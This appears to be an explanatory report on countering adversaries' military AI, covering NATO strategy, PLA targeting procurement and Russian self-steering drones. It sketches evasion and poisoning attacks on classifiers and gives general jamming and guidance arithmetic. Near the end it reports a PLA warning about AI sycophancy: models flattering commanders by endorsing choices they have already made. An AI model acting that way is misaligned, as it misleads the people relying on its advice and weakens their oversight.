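# Countering adversaries' military use of AI: threats, resilience and research needs

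## What adversarial use of AI means

Adversarial use of AI is an opponent's use of artificial intelligence, for any military purpose, against allied forces, systems or societies. "Allied" covers NATO members and close partners such as Australia and Japan. Planners are mostly concerned with China, whose armed forces are the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and Russia. An opponent can use AI to search satellite pictures for artillery, guide a drone after its radio link is lost, break into a computer network faster, or produce propaganda in the voice of an allied general. Since 2024 NATO has named protection against "adversarial use" as one of the four aims of its AI strategy.

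"AI" is a loose term, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that policy debates should avoid it as far as possible. They say "military AI" lumps together logistics planners, face-recognition services and autonomous weapons, which leads critics to take an objection to one and apply it to another, where it may not hold. For a working definition, they borrow one from the philosopher Luciano Floridi: an engineered system that, for objectives people have set, can produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, learn from data, improve its own behaviour and influence its surroundings. NATO's 1995 definition was broader and covered any capability to perform tasks generally associated with human intelligence, according to Kunertova (2026). Her source study, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, is a foresight study that the Atlantic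 Council, a Washington think tank, ran with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist.

Decision-support systems, which fuse information and suggest assessments or courses of action to commanders, date from the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that people wrote by hand. These would arguably count as AI under NATO's old test but not under Floridi's, because they didn't learn from data. Learning from data makes current systems much more capable, but it also exposes them to attacks that don't work on hand-written decision trees.

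### Models, training and inference

Suppose an army wants software that picks out tanks in drone pictures. Its engineers collect many thousands of pictures, and people label each one "tank", "truck" or "neither" to create the training data. The engineers then run the pictures through a program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the program's answers are mostly random. After each batch of pictures, a training procedure compares the answers with the human labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Once errors are rare, the engineers freeze the weights. The frozen program is a trained model, called a classifier because it sorts pictures into categories.

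Running the model on a new picture is called inference. *What Is AI?*, an explainer from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes it as inferring the correct match between a picture and a label. The output is usually a score for each label, such as 0.92 for "tank". The model's weights are a statistical fit to the pictures in the training set, not a written rule about what a tank is. A picture unlike those in the training set, such as one with snow on the ground or a vehicle nobody had photographed, can therefore produce a wrong answer with a high score. Kunertova points out that this is a standing problem for armed forces, who train their models mostly on synthetic data or data from earlier wars.

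Let *x* be a picture, *w* the model's weights and *f*(*x*, *w*) the model's answer. Training searches for the *w* that minimises the average error over all the labelled examples. Inference computes *f*(*x*, *w*) for a new *x* with *w* fixed. In evasion, an opponent alters what reaches a trained model, here *x*, so that it gives a wrong output. In poisoning, the opponent corrupts data that the model learns from or draws on, such as the labelled examples. An opponent can also copy or change the weights themselves.

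Large language models, which power chatbots, are trained in much the same way. The examples are passages of text, and the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. These models are a type of generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

"Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data," Ben Buchanan wrote in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Data, algorithms and computing power have since become a common way of dividing up an AI system, and Kunertova sorts the system's weak points the same way. In the tank example, the data are the labelled pictures and, later, the live video. The algorithms are the training procedure and the resulting model, including its weights. Computing power means the chips and the electricity, cooling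 and cables they depend on.

Civilian discussions of AI often overlook where the computing happens. An army may train its classifier in a large data centre but have to run inference offline on an edge device, a small computer aboard the drone with tight limits on size, weight and power. An opponent who wants to stop the system therefore has at least two places to attack it, the data centre at home and the drone at the front.

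Buchanan's sentence does not mention people, but Kunertova includes them. The experts she consulted judged the human the most vulnerable element of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power the least vulnerable. This ranking is informed opinion from interviews and one closed workshop in Washington, rather than a measurement. It is still a good reason to count misleading a user as a successful attack, even if the hardware and software worked as designed.

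### Who acts, and whose AI is at stake

Writers often merge three activities under one heading. They come apart once one asks who is acting and whose AI the action involves.

| Term | Who acts | Whose AI is involved | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial use of AI | The opponent | The opponent's own | Software searches satellite pictures for allied artillery |
| Attack on allied AI | The opponent | An allied system | Intruders slip mislabelled pictures into the training data of an allied tank classifier |
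| Counter-AI | Allied forces | The opponent's | Allied troops set out decoys designed to mislead the opponent's image-recognition software |

An attack on AI is any action meant to make an AI system fail, mislead its user or leak information, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Counter-AI is any action that reduces the military value of an opponent's AI. Allied forces can do this by attacking the opponent's AI systems, or by other means such as cutting off the opponent's supply of chips, which does not affect existing models.

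The word "adversarial" adds to the confusion because adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the field's standard glossary and sets out common terms for evasion, poisoning and breaches of privacy. The adversary in this literature need not have any AI. A general who asks for a briefing on "adversarial AI" may therefore want to hear about Russian drones but be told about attacks on machine-learning systems, such as altered road signs.

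In defence, robustness and resilience also need to be distinguished carefully. Robustness is the ability of a single model or component to give correct outputs when its inputs are disturbed. Resilience is the ability to keep performing a mission under attack, at a reduced level if necessary, and to recover. A classifier that still identifies a tank under camouflage netting is robust. A brigade that loses its classifier, goes back to human spotters and keeps firing at half the rate is resilient, even if its classifier was fairly fragile.

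Red-teaming, in which a team attacks a system as an opponent would, is one way to find out about either. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes something close to it at a three-day NATO exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Ukrainian specialists played an invented adversary that caused power cuts and flooding in an invented state, while AI-generated disinformation targeted public trust. By the definitions above, at least the disinformation was adversarial use of AI. It did not make the attack on the power supply an attack on AI, because a power station is not an AI system.

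### Four hard cases

Whether jamming a drone counts as counter-AI depends on what the drone's software needs. Suppose a pilot is steering a Russian attack drone by radio when allied troops jam the link, and the drone switches to onboard guidance for the last stretch. Wood and colleagues treat this "last mile targeting" as a separate class of military AI. The final approach is clearly adversarial use of AI. The jamming is electronic warfare, meaning the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's systems. It is hard to call it counter-AI, because it disrupted a radio link and, if anything, made the opponent's AI more valuable, since the drone would probably have missed without the onboard model. Dazzling the drone's camera would be counter-AI. So would jamming a group of autonomous drones that coordinate by radio, which Kunertova gives as the one case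 where jamming still works against autonomy.

An opponent might use a language model to write an order in the style of a brigade commander and send it to one of the brigade's battalions. This is adversarial use of AI with a person as the target. A skilled human forger could write the same order without AI and mislead the battalion just as badly, but with a model, forging a thousand orders takes little more effort than forging one. The case is harder to classify if the battalion's staff use a decision-support system that summarises incoming messages and the forger words the order to skew that summary, because the same message then also attacks allied AI. The categories can overlap, and there is no benefit in assigning such a case to only one.

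The painted decoy is a hard case for a different reason, which is that the definition depends on what the opponent intended. Suppose an opponent sets out a wooden tank, and both an allied soldier with binoculars and an allied classifier mistake it for a real one. If the painter meant to fool human observers, this is ordinary deception, and the classifier's mistake is a side effect. If the opponent tested patterns on a similar classifier until the score for "tank" was high, it is evasion and so an attack on AI, even though the decoy is only wood and paint. A decoy that fools both people and classifiers doesn't show which was intended. Engineers have to correct the error either way, but the distinction matters more to intelligence officers, because in the second case the opponent has learned something about how allied models behave.

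In another case, intruders use a stolen password to break into a data centre that hosts a targeting model. They use no AI, so this is not adversarial use. Whether it is an attack on AI depends on what they do inside. Copying the payroll would be ordinary espionage, but copying the model's weights, altering its training data or shutting down its servers on the morning of an offensive would each meet the definition. Kunertova holds that, compared with existing cyber risks, AI brings military systems no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability, only graver consequences. This case supports her claim, since the password, the intrusion and most of the remedies would be the same for any server. The decoy fits her claim less well, because nobody broke into anything and there is no software fault to patch. She also warns that in complex systems foreign interference is hard to tell from malfunction.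 Operators looking at a bad target list may not know for some time whether they were attacked.

### How NATO came to use the phrase

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The last of the four aims in its public summary was to safeguard against threats from "malicious use of AI by state and non-state actors". The NATO announcement, as reproduced by the news site OODA Loop, already used wording close to the later term, "the use of AI by adversaries". More importantly, the summary distinguished malicious use from interference in allied AI, which it covered in a separate section. There the allies said they should develop security certification for AI, with threat analysis and tailored security audits to "stress-test" systems. This followed a broader technology strategy from February 2021, which made the same distinction between hostile actors' use of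 new technologies and their interference with allied technologies, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* page.

By November 2023, NATO was preparing to update its artificial intelligence strategy. "We will need AI to defend ourselves," one official said (Gosselin-Malo, 2023, *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats*). Allied leaders endorsed the revised strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. Three of the four aims stayed close to the old ones. In the fourth, NATO replaced malicious use with "adversarial use of AI" and dropped the mention of state and non-state actors. It did not explain the change in the public summary.

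The heading of the passage on this aim combines minimising adversarial interference with protecting against adversarial use. Of the three paragraphs that follow, one describes the safety concerns about new AI as significant and commits NATO to influencing international norms and standards. Another covers disinformation, gendered narratives and AI-enabled information operations, which might sway elections, demoralise societies and armed forces in a conflict, and lower trust in institutions. The last calls for strategic foresight, such as planning with alternative scenarios.

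The passage is narrow, leaving out AI that finds targets, guides drones or helps intruders into networks, as well as any action against an opponent's AI. Interference appears only in the heading, and the stress tests and security certification of 2021 are missing. Other parts of the summary fill the gap a little. NATO wants to monitor how potential adversaries use AI, reduce the risk that they exploit allied technology, and build an alliance-wide system for testing AI. But the stated purpose of the testing is responsible adoption, and a system that behaves responsibly in trials can still fail when someone tries to break it.

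NATO (2024) presented AI-enabled disinformation as a concern that the 2024 strategy identified for the first time. The 2021 summary had already mentioned disinformation, but the concern there was campaigns that would turn the public against military AI. The 2024 text's new concern was the use of AI to produce disinformation.

The discussion above is based only on a summary of NATO's updated AI strategy. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted when the summary came out that the full document had not been released. The full strategy may well discuss drones and intrusions, but the summary is what NATO gave researchers and companies to work from.

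NATO does not appear to have replaced it. The timeline on its innovation page, updated on 9 November 2026, shows no AI strategy after July 2024. The newer documents are mostly about acquiring technology. In the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* of June 2025, the allies set themselves a 24-month limit for bringing new products into service. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, the heads of government wrote that they were "adopting powerful AI models" but did not mention adversarial use of AI. The strategy for communication networks that NATO (2026) released on 18 November presents AI-based command as something that better networks would enhance.

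Allied funding has advanced further than doctrine. At the Ankara summit the allies also announced Drone Edge, an initiative to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years. Some of that money will presumably go toward stopping drones with onboard AI, which would make the initiative partly a response to adversarial use of AI, although it isn't labelled as one.

Meanwhile, the consensus behind the allies' AI strategy has weakened. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published by the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argues that the second Trump administration, in its competition with China, has cast aside many of the concerns on which the strategy was built. Any third version would need approval from both Washington, which now puts speed first, and European governments, which are still asking how to bring AI into their forces safely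 and accountably.

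## AI that finds forces and advises commanders

Finding targets is one of the military uses of AI that NATO's public summary omits, and it would affect allied troops early in a war. Even an opponent with many missiles will find it hard to attack a force it can't locate. Satellites, drones and radio receivers have long collected far more data than human analysts can examine. Software now examines much of it, and decision-support systems use the results.

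### From sensor feeds to a proposed strike

US doctrine splits targeting into six steps: find something, fix it (establish where and what it is), track it, choose a weapon and when to use it, engage, and assess the damage. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) measure Chinese projects against these steps in *China's Military AI Wish List*. The steps also help explain what the software does.

Suppose an opponent is looking for an allied destroyer in the western Pacific. A radar satellite images a wide stretch of sea, a camera satellite photographs part of the same water between clouds, and a shore station picks up radio pulses. Most merchant ships also broadcast their position, course and speed for safety through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A separate model searches each feed, marks anything that could be a ship and scores each mark, much as the tank classifier did.

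The next job is data fusion, which means working out which marks belong to the same object. The software puts all the marks on one map, moves the older ones forward along their likely course and joins those that fit into a single track. It then combines the evidence. In the textbook version, which follows Bayes' rule, the odds that a track is a destroyer are

starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

where each *L* says how many times likelier a clue is if the ship is a destroyer than if it is anything else. Take some invented numbers. About one ship in a thousand in the area is a destroyer, so the odds start at 1 to 1,000. The radar outline is 50 times likelier to come from a destroyer, the lack of an AIS broadcast 10 times and the radio pulse 20 times. The product is 10,000, which turns the odds into 10 to 1, or about 91%. The radar outline alone would have left them at 1 to 20. Weak clues add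 up quickly, although the multiplication is only right if the clues are independent of one another. Engineers often train a model to do the combining instead.

The software keeps updating each track and, if the ship drops out of view, works out where to point the next satellite or drone. A decision-support system then pairs tracks with weapons. For every track *i* and launcher *j*, it estimates the chance of a hit, *p*ᵢⱼ, from the range, the missile's flight time and the age of the track. It multiplies this by *v*ᵢ, the value planners have assigned to the target, and looks for the set of pairings with the highest total. The commander sees a ranked list and a suggestion, such as firing two missiles from one battery within eight minutes, possibly with a language model's summary of the reasons. The commander can accept, change or reject the suggestion. After the strike, another model compares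 pictures from before and after to estimate the damage.

### Hiding, moving and staying silent

Ships and mobile launchers protect themselves by moving, which makes their last known position out of date. Two hours after a satellite detects it, a destroyer travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of that position, an area of some 11,300 square nautical miles. If the opponent can strike ten minutes after the image is taken, the radius is 5 nautical miles and the area about 79 square nautical miles. Cutting the delay by a factor of 12 shrinks the area by a factor of 144. AI can speed up the analysis and the paperwork, but it doesn't shorten the missile's flight time.

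Staying silent still helps, though less than it did. If the destroyer in the example switches off its radios and radars, the opponent loses the third clue and the odds fall from 10:1 to 1:2, or one chance in three. That is too low to justify firing a missile but high enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look. Switching off AIS makes the ship stand out, because few ships remain unidentified once software has matched the merchant traffic to its broadcasts. Allied navies are buying the same capability. *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to 'fingerprint' dark fleets in the Pacific* (Vincent, 2026) reported a US Navy contract for AI that identifies such "dark" ships, for use with the other members of the Quad (Australia, India and Japan).

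On land, change detection makes it harder to hide. A vehicle under a net may look like a bush in a single picture, but a picture from the day before will show no bush there, and an infrared sensor may pick up the warm engine underneath. Software can compare images of every field in a province every day. It will also produce many false alarms, such as tractors, and decoys exploit this weakness.

Submarines are the hardest forces to find. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so an adversary has to rely on sound or on the slight distortion that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Both are faint against the background. AI can help by learning what the background normally looks like, but it can't detect a submarine if no signal from it reaches the sensor.

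### Four levels of evidence

A particular opponent may lack a technique that works in principle. Claims about an opponent's AI are based on four kinds of evidence, which commentators often fail to distinguish.

| Level | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ambition | A speech, or an article in a military journal | Whether anyone is building the system |
| Procurement | A request for bids, or notice of a contract award | Whether the product works and units use it |
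| Exercise | Reports of troops using the system in training | Whether it works against an enemy who jams, hides and deceives |
| Combat use | Officials' accounts or captured equipment from a war | How much the AI contributed to the result |

Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation in three overlapping phases: mechanisation, informatisation (networks and data) and "intelligentization", the use of AI and related technologies. "Intelligentized" warfare belongs to the third phase. Bresnick (2024) reports in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on the concept and had deliberately kept its definitions vague. Probasco and colleagues describe two operational concepts that make it more concrete. In system destruction warfare, the PLA would paralyse an opponent by striking the communication networks, sensors and command systems that hold its forces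 together. In multi-domain precision warfare, it would use AI to help find weak points to strike.

President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in July 2026 that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University went further in the journal *China Military Science*, calling for algorithms to draw up optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*).

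### What the PLA asked for

The best public source on the second level, procurement, is the study by Probasco and colleagues at CSET. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Most were open tenders, requests for quotations or notices of intent to buy, and the PLA aimed them especially at companies that had not worked for it before.

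To build the dataset, the researchers searched a larger set of procurement documents for keywords and used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to help judge which were AI-related. The model also translated the documents and extracted the project details, and the researchers checked a subset of this work by hand. They then read a large share of the documents to identify those on command, sensing, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data labelling and hardware that might run AI, so 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. They found no request for a major weapon system.

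Maritime requests stand out. The PLA wanted software that fuses data from several kinds of sensor to follow ships, learns the routine pattern of AIS traffic and recognises underwater objects from sonar. It also wanted torpedoes that home more accurately. Many of the requests were for models of ocean noise, salinity and temperature layers. These models help distinguish a submarine from its surroundings, but they are just as useful to oceanographers and fishing fleets. Their military purpose is assumed because the buyer was the PLA.

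For space operations, the PLA asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it, and let satellites in low orbits observe those higher up. It also wanted tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. The evidence is weaker here because the requests were short, "algorithm" may have meant ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean just an object.

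In its decision-support requests, the PLA sought strategic systems that read news, social media and business data to forecast unrest and political tension. Closer to the front, it wanted software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources by target location, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking, and only a few covered damage assessment. To judge from these documents, the PLA was focusing mostly on the first half of the targeting chain.

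Budgets were mostly small and deadlines often only three to six months. The paper interprets this as prototyping, with the PLA running many cheap trials and expecting little from any one of them. But units may instead be buying fashionable software piecemeal, and the pieces may never work together. The requests don't show which explanation is right. Many of them also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which is odd if the PLA is looking for new ideas.

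The authors note that their dataset holds only public documents, so it leaves out anything the PLA buys in secret. They also don't count requests by technique or military task, because many documents are too vague or cover several at once. Their finding that the PLA concentrated on the sea is therefore a judgement from reading the documents, not a count. Outsiders would struggle to check that judgement because the documents are no longer online and the authors don't cite individual ones, though they invite questions. They also acknowledge that a request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product.

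### What the PLA paid for

A contract award is stronger evidence than a request, because it names a supplier that has agreed to do the work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so this total is on the order of a thousandth of two years' spending. It leaves out secret contracts, so the true figure is almost certainly higher.

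The number of awards from May to December, the months that can be compared across both years, rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. That is a 20% increase, although the study reports 16%.

Some of the contracts are for steps in the targeting chain. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won one for AI that distinguishes magnetic anomalies, which can be used to look for submarines. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". Northwestern Polytechnical University received close to $167,000 to develop a decision and control system that combines people and machines. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in the two years, according to a press report carried by Magzter. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects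 sensors to weapons, and another was for tracking fast-moving targets.

State-owned companies won larger contracts, worth $747,000 on average, against $170,000 for firms that reported no state ownership. But 243 of the 338 organisations with at least two awards were firms that reported no state ownership. The United States had sanctioned few of these firms, which makes it harder to cut off the PLA's supply of AI.

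### Exercises and combat

Evidence of China's use of this kind of AI in exercises comes mainly from Chinese state media. *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026), a PLA Daily article on "AI thinking" in combat training, describes an intelligent system operating during a live exercise between opposing forces at an army training base. PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, China's high command, so it is unlikely to publicise a trial that went badly.

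China and Russia both took part in Center-2026, an exercise in Russia that ended in early October. Chinese state television reported that drone "swarms" gave ground combat groups precise information on targets, according to Li (2026), in *Chinese PLA completes Russia's Center-2026 exercise with 99A tanks, unmanned systems*. The two armies are evidently practising passing targets quickly from drones to troops. It is less clear whether AI picked out the targets, because a soldier watching a video link could have done it.

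China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has no modern combat record to examine. Russia is fighting one now, but apart from self-steering drones, its link to AI-based targeting in combat is hard to establish. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) connects Russia to strikes by another state, but supplying images is different from supplying software that analyzes them. For AI that finds targets, Russia belongs at the exercise level, though this placement is provisional because an army at war has good reason to keep such systems secret.

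Iran's case is in some ways the most worrying, but it is also unclear. Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, Iran obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before its missiles hit a base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. Beijing denied involvement, and the officials did not accuse it of taking part directly. i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026) adds that Iran had images from before and after the attack, which an attacker would want for the "fix" and "assess" steps.

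Tracking ships is better evidence of fast processing than finding bases, which don't move and can be found with a single good picture. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) relayed a report that Chinese geospatial data had improved Iran's ability to track ships through the Strait of Hormuz, though the processing could be the work of AI or of many human analysts. Iran has used satellite data in combat, but its use of AI to read that data remains unproven. The US government was worried enough to ask private satellite companies to restrict their imagery of the region, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported in November.

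In the clearest case of combat use, the United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran (Сизов). At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026). Israel and Ukraine have comparable decision-support systems. None of these states is an opponent of the allies, but their experience makes it hard to argue that such software is only experimental, though it is much weaker evidence of whether the PLA could use it well.

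### Doubts about the PLA, including its own

Many Chinese experts had doubts about military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

Some authors complained that some military records existed only on paper, that China had little combat data for training its models, and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of war. Even data from a real battle, they argued, would be hard to label reliably because of the confusion and the enemy's deceptions. Others complained of mediocre sensors, fragile data links and weak testing standards. These authors may not have known about secret progress, which would make them too pessimistic. But they may also have understated the problems, because criticising the PLA in print can damage a career.

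Political pressure may also distort the data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute commentary *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argues that subordinates filter their reports to please the leadership, and that models trained on those reports would be too optimistic as well. This is plausible, but it is an inference, and the commentary gives no example of such a model. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers some support. It lists falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the ways corruption might weaken the PLA. A model trained on such records would overrate the units concerned.

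Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects this distrust to Xi's purges, which have removed five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022.

Officially, the human commander still decides. Lim's keyword search of PLA Daily found that articles explicitly leaving the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. A keyword count can show only what the high command continues to approve for print, not what officers believe. The official position is hard to reconcile with a serving general's call to automate decisions. It also faces a practical difficulty, because AI advice is most useful to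 a commander who can tell when it is wrong, and the purges have left fewer experienced commanders.

Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that a PLA Daily article had warned of AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear and even to endorse plain errors. The article blamed training methods and human feedback. If people reward answers they like, a model learns to agree with them. It could then confirm a choice the commander had already made and leave out the alternatives. This would add to the problem in an army where subordinates already hesitate to bring bad news.

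Jones and colleagues drew partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with the PLA. They concluded that the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means striking targets that nobody planned for in advance and is the job for which it wants much of this software. They also call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles heel", although the Chinese navy is working on both. In 2021 CSET expected the PLA to keep investing in AI over the next five to ten years to erode the US undersea advantage. The PLA has clearly made that investment, but five years on the advantage seems largely intact.

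### Which doubts newer AI has weakened

The articles that Bresnick read were written before capable language models became widespread, and one of their main complaints is now largely outdated. Several authors described AI as "weak", suited to narrow tasks with clear boundaries and unable to handle abstract concepts or reason by itself. Current models work through long technical problems, write software and handle text, images and speech together. The PLA has been trying to buy this kind of AI. Its requests for proposals include one for "large foundation models" that work across video, images, speech, text and code, and others for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China's domestic chip supply may still hold the PLA back, and Сизов reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have sought advanced Nvidia chips.

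The shortage of data is a smaller problem than it was. A model already trained on a huge general collection of pictures and text needs far fewer military examples than one trained from scratch, and it can process scanned paper records that were never typed up. But it can't supply experience from a war that China hasn't fought, and it may not detect that an officer invented a readiness report.

Better small models also reduce the need for high-bandwidth data links. A drone can use an onboard edge device to recognise a ship and send a few dozen bytes of coordinates instead of a video stream. A jammer can still block that message, and the bandwidth advantage mostly disappears under water.

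An early concern about trusting AI advice was that the AI couldn't explain its recommendations. Newer models can give detailed reasons on request, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. If the model also tends to agree with its user, a fluent explanation may make bad advice harder to spot.

AI progress has done the least to resolve doubts about the PLA's commanders, the honesty of its reporting and its undersea sensors. The PLA can replace a model in a three-month contract, but training a generation of officers willing to contradict their superiors takes far longer. These weaknesses would also make some targets harder to find than others. The PLA could be very good at finding an air base even if it struggles to follow a moving destroyer, let alone a submarine.

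## Weapons that steer without a radio link

Drones account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most still have a pilot, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. Jamming the radio is a cheap way to stop them, because one jammer can cover a stretch of road and needs no ammunition. Jamming is much less effective against a drone that can finish the attack without its pilot.

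### What a jammer interrupts

A piloted drone depends on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the signal. Over open ground, a signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming to commands at the drone is about

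(*P*ⱼ / *P*ₚ) × (*D* / *d*)²

where *P*ⱼ and *P*ₚ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, *D* is the distance from the pilot to the drone and *d* the distance from the jammer to the drone. Suppose both transmit at the same power, the pilot is 10 km away and the jammer sits on a vehicle 500 m from the drone. The jamming is then 400 times as strong as the commands. Pilots can switch frequencies or use a relay, but the ratio keeps rising as the drone closes in. They are most likely to lose control in the last few hundred metres, which is also where hills and buildings tend to block the signal of a low-flying drone.

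Long-range drones often use satellite navigation to fly to a set of coordinates. The satellite signals are very faint at the ground, so they are also easy to jam, and a drone without them slowly drifts off course.

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming without AI by unreeling a thin cable that carries commands and video. Russia began to cause Ukraine serious trouble with them in mid-2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that tracks the war.

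The other way is to move the pilot's work on board, so that neither navigation nor attack needs a radio. To navigate, the drone's computer estimates its position from motion sensors, compares the camera's view of the ground with stored pictures of the area, and corrects the estimate when it finds a match. Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated this way in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) notes in a study of Russian autonomous weapons. To attack, the drone uses tracking software that takes a small patch of the image containing the target, finds the most similar patch in the next frame, and steers to keep it in the centre.

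| Stage of flight | What a piloted drone needs | What a self-steering drone needs | What can still defeat the self-steering drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Command and video links | A stored flight plan | A wrong starting position |
| Cruise | Both links, often satellite navigation too | Motion sensors, and a camera matched to stored terrain pictures | Cloud, darkness, fresh snow, open water |
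| Search | Video link | Camera and a trained model | Concealment, or objects unlike the training data |
| Choice of target | Both links | A trained model | A wrong classification |
| Final approach | Both links, just when jamming is strongest | Camera and tracking software | Smoke, obstacles, a lost lock |

### Lock-on, target choice and swarms

Many drones called "autonomous" steer themselves only in the last stage of flight (the last row of the table). With this last-stage guidance, a pilot flies the drone to the area, picks a target on the screen and tells the software to lock on. The drone can then lose its link and still hit the target. Until lock-on, jamming works as well as ever, so the jammer has to cut the link before the pilot can lock on. If better cameras and software double the distance at which a lock is possible, the jammer needs about four times the power to have the same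 effect at that distance.

With independent target choice, the drone does not need a pilot even to pick the target. Planners load a route and a list of object types, and a model like the tank classifier searches the camera's view for anything on the list. There is no command link for a jammer to break. The defender also loses some warning, because many drone detectors rely on picking up radio traffic between drone and pilot.

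Drones in a swarm divide up the work among themselves. If they do this by radio, a defender can jam the links, but that only stops them from cooperating. Suppose six drones attack six vehicles, and working links let each drone take a different one. If jamming leaves each drone to pick at random, they will attack about four different vehicles on average, so jamming saves about two vehicles but does not stop the attack.

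Drones can also cooperate by sight. The Institute for the Study of War describes a group of six Russian drones, seen in May 2025, whose wings were painted in different colours so that they could recognise one another. But drones that arrive together are not necessarily cooperating, because they may have been launched at the same time with the same instructions.

### What Russia has used

Russia began using machine vision in its Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, with mixed results. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed hits on artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed the drone attacking a camouflaged target.

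The V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence described in June 2025, was a bigger step. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front and that its main feature was searching for and selecting targets itself. It ran on a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian module made for robots. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* put its reach at up to 60 km behind the front, where it looked for matches to stored images of tanks, artillery and air defences.

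Jamming can't stop Russia's V2U drone from matching its camera view to stored terrain photographs and carrying on. The drone also has a satellite navigation module and a radio relay, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, and a pilot can take over through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Jamming can take these away, so a summary in an incident database, the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), goes too far in calling the V2U immune to electronic countermeasures.

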